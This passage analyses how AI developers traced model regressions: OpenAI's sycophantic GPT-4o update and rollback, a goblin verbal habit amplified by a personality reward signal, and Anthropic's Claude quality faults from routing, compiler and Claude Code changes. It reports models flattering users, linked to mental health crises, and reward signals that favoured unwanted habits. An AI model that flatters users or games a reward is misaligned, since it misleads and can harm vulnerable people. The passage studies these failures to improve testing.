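The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is limited. The company called it an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". A stronger test would be an ablation, in which staff retrain the model with one change removed at a time and measure the sycophancy of each version. OpenAI published no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, reporting that staff examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the view that user ratings contributed, but it comes from inside the same company and does not show how much of the change the ratings caused. OpenAI later gave more evidence when it traced a different habit in its models to one reward signal.

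The new reward signal, added in April, also cannot explain sycophancy that was already present in March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. That version may have learned from user ratings in some other way, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, describes such feedback as part of how the company normally shapes its models.

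### What the rollback restored

To roll back a whole model, a company needs the earlier weights, their settings, and enough computing capacity to serve the old version while it withdraws the new one. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI spread the change over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

A rollback reverses every difference between the two versions at once, so it can work even when nobody knows what caused the problem. But engineers can't tell from it which difference caused the problem. The fault may also remain in the training recipe and return with the next update, so they still have to find it before they can safely reuse the improvements they withdrew.

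Besides restoring the older weights, OpenAI changed the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, as its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records. Any improvement users noticed after 29 April could therefore have come from the older weights, the new system prompt or both.

The restored version, known to staff as GG, was one of the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic, although OpenAI described its answers as more balanced than HH's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. GG was the last version in service before HH, but it had not passed a sycophancy test either, because OpenAI's release process did not include one when the company approved it.

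In May 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, questioned in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* whether the rollback had solved the problem. There was good reason for doubt, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as acting as a yes-man for some people throughout the spring and summer. Their newspaper, the New York Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not tie these cases to one version, and HH, the withdrawn version, was in service for only a few days.

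### Behaviour as a reason to block a release

OpenAI promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a release, even if the evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. It did not specify how strong a tester's objection had to be to block a release, or who would decide when testers disagreed.

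OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. During training, it had scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, the GPT-5 model gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

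The results from real users are the stronger evidence, because they did not depend on a fixed set of prompts. But OpenAI did not report whether it used a separate grader for the tests. If the training and the tests shared a grader, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only what that grader recognised as flattery, and the tests could have missed other kinds. The comparison also left out HH, so it cannot be used to measure how far the April update departed from earlier versions.

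OpenAI soon made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In the announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user's post on the company's forum, OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced evaluation sets for emotional reliance and mental health, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

These subjects have since replaced sycophancy in the published results for ChatGPT's everyday models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but gives no separate sycophancy score. Neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 models. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally dependent. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy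 internally, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether it has risen since GPT-5.

The evidence also conflicted for the August 2026 release. In the simulated self-harm conversations, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, the company went ahead despite a warning, but this time the live experiments tracked bad answers as well as what users liked, and OpenAI published the unfavourable result.

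OpenAI has been less consistent about release notes. In its entry for 25 April 2025, it mentioned subtle changes that made GPT-4o "more proactive" but left out the new reward signal. The company later promised to explain known limitations even for small updates. It did so for a voice update in June 2025, warning of lower audio quality and occasional unintended sounds. But an entry for GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 has one sentence about tone and phrasing and lists no limitations.

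OpenAI has also worked on finding faults for which it has no specific test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers had an unreleased model write new replies in past conversations. They used these replies to estimate how often the model would misbehave and to look for unfamiliar problems before release. Across four GPT-5-series releases, the estimates were informative and more accurate than those based on deliberately difficult conversations. The researchers found it hard to simulate the results of tool calls realistically.

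*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another method, which uses a reasoning model to search users' replies in real conversations for signs of model faults. A user who writes "that's wrong" leaves useful evidence in the log. Sycophancy is harder to find this way, because a user who enjoys the flattery may never object.

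## OpenAI's goblins: tracing a habit to its training data

In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that its models were increasingly mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, even in answers about law or software. The habit did little harm, but it passed from one model to the next through training. No single mention broke a rule, so staff could measure the problem only by counting how often such words appeared across many logged answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, describes how staff traced the habit from those logs to a reward signal, and then to the data used to train later models.

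### The first count

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company began to check for specific verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

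Neither figure alarmed the company. A percentage increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate, which OpenAI did not publish. If the number of answers containing "goblin" had risen from 4 in 100,000 before the launch to 11 in 100,000 afterwards, the increase would be 175%, but most users would never have seen one. OpenAI also does not mention an agreed level at which such a count would trigger an investigation.

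The habit may be older than GPT-5.1. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found "gremlin" in a conversation with GPT-4o from 23 November 2024, a year before the count, and again in March 2025. One person's chats cannot show how common the habit was, and "gremlin" is an ordinary word for an unexplained fault in a machine. But the chats make it less likely that the habit began with GPT-5.5 or with OpenClaw, an agent program that adds many of its own instructions to prompts. Some people suspected these two causes when the story became public in April 2026.

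### Splitting the logs by personality

In March 2026, users noticed the problem in GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, posted on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 complained that the word appeared in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. OpenAI began a second analysis and this time found a lead in the metadata.

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which changed the system prompt. Staff sorted responses by this setting and found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

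Suppose that 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions. Nerdy would account for 2,500 responses and 200 mentions, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain 100 mentions, or about 1 per 1,000. The Nerdy rate is therefore about 78 times the rate for all other responses:

(0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

The average over all responses, 3 per 1,000, would have hidden this difference. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives further figures from OpenAI's charts, which compare goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2:

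| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | About 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | About 8 |
| Friendly | +265% | About 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | About 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Decrease | Below 1 |

OpenAI reasoned that if the models were only following an internet trend, the word would have spread more evenly. This inference is fair, but the breakdown alone does not prove that the Nerdy setting caused the mentions, because people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, where goblins are common. To rule this out, staff could send the same questions to the model with and without the Nerdy instructions.

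Those instructions told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, and OpenAI considered them a partial explanation. But the published passages do not mention any creatures, and an unchanged system prompt cannot by itself explain an increase from one model to the next. The habit had grown over several releases, so staff suspected that training was amplifying it.

The November check did not lead OpenAI to the Nerdy personality. If staff had broken down the count of goblin mentions by personality then, they might have found the link about four months earlier, although the mentions may have been less concentrated in that personality at the time.

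### Auditing the reward signal

During reinforcement learning, a model typically produces several answers to the same task. If developers keep these answers and the score from each reward signal, they can check later which answers each signal scored higher. OpenAI's staff made this check with help from Codex, the company's coding agent, by comparing outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither word.

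For example, a model might give eight explanations of why a program crashes. The three that mention a goblin average 0.74 on one reward signal, and the other five average 0.66. The difference, 0.08, is the uplift associated with the word. Comparing answers to the same task matters because a fantasy story may mention goblins more often than an answer to a tax question and also score higher for unrelated reasons.

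The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If these words had no effect on the score, the expected share would be about half.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not give. If the result was 16 out of 21, an unbiased signal would produce one at least that high in about one audit in 75. If it was 160 out of 210, chance alone would practically never produce it. The percentage also does not show how large the uplift was, though even a small advantage can have a large effect when training applies it many thousands of times.

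The audit found that answers with creature words tended to score higher, but the words themselves may not have caused the higher scores. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Staff could test this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again. If the score hardly changed, the signal was rewarding the general style, and other odd words could replace "goblin". OpenAI reported no such test. Its account gives no sign of a software fault, unlike a case at Anthropic in which reward code received the wrong input.

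### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other answers. To find out whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked the two words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Two rates can grow by the same proportion and still be very different in size. If the rate under the Nerdy prompt rose from 2% of answers to 8%, and the rate without it from 0.05% to 0.2%, both would have quadrupled. A tester who read a few hundred answers without the prompt might not have noticed the second increase.

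The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation. The same weights produce the answers in both conditions, so training that changes the model under one prompt can also change it under another. But another cause, such as a second reward signal or a new batch of training data, could have raised both rates. Training the model without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether mentions still rose in ordinary answers. OpenAI described no such experiment and wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

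The figures for the released models also complicate the explanation. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality but 1.6-fold under the default one, and they fell under two others. Perhaps the tracked training run accounted for only part of the change between the releases, or other training suppressed the habit in the more sober personalities. OpenAI did not explain the difference.

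The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often use answers from earlier models for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. OpenAI described a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the word "goblin", so the model uses the word more often. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning examples, and a model trained on them becomes even more likely to use the word.

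In a simple version of this loop, 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin. The developers select high-scoring answers as examples for the next model, and because the reward favours goblins, 2% of the selected answers mention one. If each new model reproduces the rate in its examples and the developers keep selecting in the same way, the share doubles every round and reaches 8% after three, without anyone having asked for goblins. Hospitals face a related problem when they retrain a model on outcomes that its own alerts have changed.

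Staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This check was necessary because the loop could not have worked this way without those words in the data. But OpenAI did not publish the number of examples, their share of the data or how many came from Nerdy answers. With metadata showing which model wrote each example and under which personality, staff could tell whether the words came from the rewarded answers or from somewhere else. They would still need another ablation to measure the examples' effect.

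OpenAI also did not explain how the words first arose. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers that a model already produces, so the model must have used the words at least a few times before the reward could favour them.

### Remedies for current and later models

| Remedy | Timing | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | Mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4 | Answers from models already in service, without changing their weights |
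| Remove the reward signal that favoured goblins | Announced on 29 April 2026 | Models trained afterwards |
| Filter creature words in training data | Announced on 29 April 2026 | Models trained afterwards |
| Add an instruction to Codex | After staff began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex; public by 28 April 2026 | GPT-5.5's answers in Codex |

OpenAI's chart shows a drop in goblin mentions for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and the company attributes the drop to retiring the Nerdy personality. If former Nerdy users then got goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds. The remaining third came from responses that the retirement did not affect.

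GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It was never released with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 acquired the habit in training, since the Nerdy prompt was no longer there to produce it. The comparison does not show how much of the increase came from the fine-tuning examples, because GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.4 in many other ways.

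Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. A log search for the word "goblin" could have missed that drawing.

OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless a creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026). A rollback, which OpenAI had used to fix the flattering GPT-4o update, would have been a poor choice because GPT-5.4 had the same habit and lacked GPT-5.5's improvements.

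OpenAI publishes Codex's code, so the instruction became public before the explanation did. Gizmodo considered whether the creatures might be marker words for detecting attempts to manipulate the prompt, but thought random words would suit that purpose better. A dated note beside the instruction explaining the reason for it would have prevented such guesses. It would also help OpenAI's engineers decide when they can safely delete the line.

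PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution" that left the root cause in place. That is true of GPT-5.5, whose weights stayed the same, but OpenAI had also changed the training process for later models. In the meantime, adding an instruction was much quicker than retraining the model.

Such instructions can have side effects. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an outside user's blog post from April 2026, describes asking several models ten times each whether goblins are good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" every time without a system prompt and "good" every time with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. The line about goblins may not be the cause, since the Codex prompt contains thousands of other words. OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex with GPT-5.5 and deletes only the lines that mention goblins. Asking the same question in Codex with and without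 those lines would isolate their effect.

### The cost of filtering by word

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data further, it found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal habits. But most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that treated all these words alike would have removed a lot of good material.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 examples with "goblin" and 1,000 with "frog". Reviewers judge the word out of place in 900 of the goblin examples but only 100 of the frog examples. Deleting every goblin example would remove 900 bad answers and 100 good ones, while deleting every frog example would remove only 100 bad answers and 900 good ones. Before filtering, staff can estimate these proportions by reading a random sample of perhaps 200 examples for each word.

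Even an example with an unwanted goblin may be worth keeping, since a single silly metaphor might appear in a long, accurate answer about tax law. Instead of deleting the whole answer, staff could rewrite the sentence, or they could delete only examples in which the creature has nothing to do with the question. Both methods need a person or another model to judge the context, which is slower than a word search and introduces new errors. OpenAI wrote that it filtered data "containing creature-words", but did not say whether it deleted whole examples or how it treated legitimate uses.

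A word filter can also miss the underlying habit. If training still rewards whimsical metaphors, a model trained on text with fewer goblins may start to write about imps instead. To test the repair, staff would need to count a wider range of creatures and metaphors and compare the rates with those of a model from before the problem began. They should also ask the new model about folklore and amphibians to check that it still uses the filtered words where they are appropriate.

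### GPT-5.5 and its successors

The habit continued after OpenAI announced its repairs. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (5 May 2026) lists eight goblin phrases from one long conversation about a presentation, including "the spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin". This is weak evidence against the repairs, because the training changes came too late for GPT-5.5 and the instruction OpenAI described was for Codex. A single conversation can also make the problem look worse than it is, since a model tends to repeat words already used in the chat. In a comment on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a user reported seeing more goblins every other turn after telling GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblin. It therefore makes sense to count the share of conversations with at least one goblin as well as total mentions.

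OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 models on 6 August. The GPT-5.6 models could have benefited from the changes to the reward and the data if their training started late enough. OpenAI does not appear to have published a goblin count for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so it is unknown whether the habit survived in them.

One indirect clue comes from DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex*, a guide to using the Chinese company's models with OpenAI's coding agent. In August 2026, the guide contained a set of Codex instructions that included a rule against certain platitudes, which came directly before the goblin rule in the GPT-5.5 prompt, but not the goblin rule itself. OpenAI may have dropped the goblin rule because newer models no longer needed it, or DeepSeek may have edited the text. OpenAI had also begun to recommend shorter prompts, so it may have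 cut the rule for length, whether or not the habit persisted. According to Vaughan's *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), the company's July guidance reported that leaner system prompts raised scores in its internal coding tests by 10–15%.

Outsiders can look for the habit, but a short test can easily miss it. The user in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* spent about an hour asking GPT-5.5 for things like a creature beginning with "G", and it answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. The user took such results as evidence against a cause in training based on human ratings. OpenAI's post then traced the habit to a training reward. The goblins had been appearing in metaphors, and one-word answers leave no room for those. The samples were also small. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time.

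Arena, a website where people compare AI models, had better evidence because it counted creature words in its own traffic, where no system prompt forbade them. Its chart confirmed that OpenAI's models had been using these words more. Repeating the count for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 would help show whether the changes to training worked.

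## Claude's quality complaints: unchanged models, faulty systems around them

The goblin habit of OpenAI's models came from training and was part of their weights. In August 2025, and again in March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, although Anthropic had not changed the weights. The complaints were justified both times, but the causes were in the systems around the models, including the software that assigns requests to servers, the code that chooses each word and the system prompt. Each episode had three separate causes with overlapping dates, and Anthropic needed weeks to tell them apart.

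In 2025, Claude came in three sizes: Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large). Anthropic ran them on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers could use them through Anthropic's own apps and API (which lets other programs call a model), Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, sets out the company's standard that users should get answers of the same quality whichever platform handles their request. That standard was the approved range, and all three of the 2025 faults breached it.

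### Three faults in August 2025

| Fault | Start | Models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August, much worse from 29 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed on 4 September; complete on Anthropic's platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, later on Bedrock |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
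| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

From 5 August, the routing error sent some ordinary short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model. That version would have a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, or pieces of words. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

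About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The fault affected a small share of requests, but it reached many users because each of them sent many requests. If every new session had a 1% chance of going to a wrong server, a user who opened 35 sessions would have about a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. Routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one programmer could repeatedly get bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing.

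The output corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Replies to English prompts might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

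Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's first public notice, in which the company reported that Opus 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. Anthropic blamed an update to the software that runs the model and had already rolled the update back for Opus 4.1. The dates match those of the output corruption, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. If this was the same fault, the first rollback ended it for the models with known problems but not for Sonnet 4.

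### The workaround that hid a compiler fault

Anthropic exposed the third fault by fixing a different problem. In December 2024, engineers had found that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers traced the problem to numerical precision. Claude computes its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so XLA, the compiler that translates the code into instructions for the chip, converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4006 both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. A 16-bit operation would treat them as equal, while a 32-bit operation would rank one above the other. Such mismatches could remove the most probable token from consideration.

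The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Deleting the workaround exposed a second fault that it had masked for eight months. This fault was in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. Its errors should affect only the least probable tokens, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it returned completely wrong results.

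The fault was hard to catch because it depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so replaying a bad conversation might not reproduce the fault.

Engineers solved this with a minimal reproducer, the smallest program that still triggers a fault. An engineer makes one by removing parts of the failing system, such as the conversation, the model and most of the serving code, and checking after each removal that the error still occurs, so the cause must be in what remains. Anthropic's reproducer gave correct results on ordinary processors, which pointed to the TPU version of the operation rather than the logic of Anthropic's code. The compiler's engineers could then work on the fault without access to Claude or any user's conversation.

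A reproducer can also give false confidence. On 11 August, Anthropic had added one to its code that correctly explained the December problem, so it judged the workaround unnecessary. The reproducer established one cause of the missing tokens, but it did not show that this was the only fault the workaround prevented. Running the new code with and without the workaround, on every model and at many batch sizes, would have been a better test. A note beside the workaround would not have helped much, because nobody knew about the second fault when Anthropic wrote the workaround.

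Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact version of top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, covers the second episode. This time the problems affected only Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, while the API worked normally.

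| Change | In effect | Models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Earlier default restored |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Code repaired in version 2.1.101 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Line removed in version 2.1.116 |

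Effort is a setting that controls how much Claude reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in an in-product message. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, yet most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more prominent. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The software had worked as staff intended. A log that recorded only the model's name would not have shown the change, because only the effort setting differed.

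The second change did contain a fault. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can see at each turn why it made its earlier edits and commands. Anthropic caches recent history to avoid processing it again for each request, but the cache expires when a session is idle. Resuming a very long session then requires a lot of processing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who gave the extreme case of a user with 900,000 tokens of history. That user's first message after an hour's break would use up a significant part of their usage allowance.

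To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A coding error made the software delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. The history still contained Claude's edits but not the reasons for them, and users found Claude forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache. Anthropic believes this caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that some users were reaching their usage limits unusually fast.

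The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic instructed it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Unlike the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, this one had gone through several weeks of internal testing, which showed no sign of harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the line after it was linked to a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

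### How a small fault disappears in an average

A fault in a small share of requests barely changes the overall success rate. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of tasks, and a fault affecting 0.8% of requests cuts their success rate to 50%. The overall rate becomes 0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 50% = 79.76%, a fall of 0.24 percentage points.

To detect a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, staff need roughly this many requests in each group:

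n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Comparison | Success rates | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests before and after the fault, with 0.8% affected | 80% and 79.76% | About 438,000 |
| The same, with 16% affected | 80% and 75.2% | About 1,200 |
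| Normal servers and faulty servers | 80% and 50% | About 36 |

The fault is equally bad for an affected user in all three rows. Staff need hundreds of thousands of requests to detect it in the overall average but only a few dozen to detect it by comparing servers, so recording which server handled each request makes the fault much easier to find. If staff don't know which servers to suspect, they may have to compare many groups, and they then need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. With 100 groups, the number of requests needed rises only from 36 to about 85 per group.

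Anthropic seems to have recorded which kind of server received each request, since it could later work out the share of misrouted requests in a single hour. But it lacked a measure of answer quality for each kind of server. Companies rarely learn whether the answer to a real request was right, but they can send the same test tasks to every group of servers and compare the scores. Anthropic promised something close to this in 2025, when it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

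The label also has to record the condition that the fault depends on. A server name would have been little help with the compiler fault, which depended on batch size, or with the deleted reasoning, which depended on whether a session had been idle. In another case described by InfoQ, users found that Claude Code was passing some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which only the detailed version of the log showed. One user pointed out that in an automated process, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

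### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic tested its systems before both episodes, using benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks. In 2025, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance from run to run. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token breaks a line of code, the model may repair it a few steps later, and the test records a success even though a user would have waited longer and paid for the extra steps.

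The 3% drop in 2026 was easy to miss for similar reasons. If it meant a fall from 80% to 77%, staff would need about 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 runs of each, the chance would be only about 20%. A report of "no regressions" can therefore mean that the test was too small, so it should state the smallest drop the test could reliably have detected.

A test can also be too easy. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model at low, medium and high effort on a piece of code with eight planted faults and on ten mathematics and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and he found a difference only in time. A lower default effort would pass such a test even if it caused serious trouble on long, difficult work. Saxton notes that his tasks cannot show where effort helps.

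Many Anthropic employees were not using the public version of Claude Code, which weakened a check that should expose faults formal tests miss. An internal experiment with message queuing made the deleted-reasoning fault harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the external version. The fault had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A list of the experiments active in each session would have let staff reproduce a customer's exact conditions.

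Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated review tool on the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had the related code repositories for context, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the company already knew which change was at fault, and it did not report how often the tool would raise false warnings on harmless changes.

Outright failures are much easier to notice than poor answers, because a server can count failed requests automatically, while a poor answer counts as a completed request. When some Claude models began returning errors in about 10% of requests on 16 June 2026, Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes later and ended the problem within two hours, according to the company's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

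### Matching complaints to changes

Complaints were the first sign in both episodes, but they are hard to interpret. Willison said that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. People move on to harder tasks or remember a few bad answers. In early August 2025, when the routing error affected under 1% of requests, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

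Complaints then jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Staff did not immediately connect the two, because the change was routine and they had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes.

Linking a complaint to a change requires records of both, with fields in common. The change log records when each change was made, which component it affected, and which models, platforms and users it reached. A complaint includes the time, model, platform and software version, and preferably a request identifier. Staff can then check whether complaints rose after a change among the users it reached and stayed level among everyone else.

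They can also compare each server group's share of complaints with its share of requests, the same method used to link the goblins to the Nerdy personality. Matching complaints to changes by date works only if the change log includes routine changes, since a log of model releases alone would have had no entry for 29 August.

Dates can also rule out causes. A user who found Claude forgetful on 20 March 2026 cannot have encountered the deleted-reasoning fault, which began six days later. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three causes was present in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code. Yet the complaints were national news by 14 April, when *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on them. Some people may have been describing earlier weeks or using an old version, and others may have had a problem that Anthropic never identified. A version number in each complaint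 would help separate these groups.

The effects of two changes made on the same day are harder to separate. Anthropic introduced the length limits together with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and Maier (2026) notes in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that users considered the new model worse than its predecessor. For the first four days, Claude Code users could have been reacting to either the model or the prompt. Comparing Claude Code with the same model on the API, which did not have the Claude Code prompt, would have helped separate the two effects.

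Anthropic's own dates are not always precise enough for this work. Its 2025 postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the release that exposed the compiler fault. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the end of that fault to 5 September, a day later than the postmortem does. The log also shows that the diagnosis changed. Anthropic listed two faults as resolved on 9 September, then found three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

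Claude Code users can now do some of the matching themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists changes by version and date, and a command shows users which version they have. A change on Anthropic's servers, such as the one to load balancing, does not come with a new version, so users could not find it this way.

Some critics thought Anthropic took too long to explain itself. The software publication LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre, who pointed out that the 2026 postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change. The criticism is fair, although Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting at the time. The two hidden problems lasted 15 days and 4 days.

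### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the harmful prompt line by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning its evaluations. If the score rises when a line is removed, that line was probably harmful. Ablating a prompt takes far less compute than ablating a training change, such as the reward signals behind ChatGPT's flattery, because it doesn't require retraining the model.

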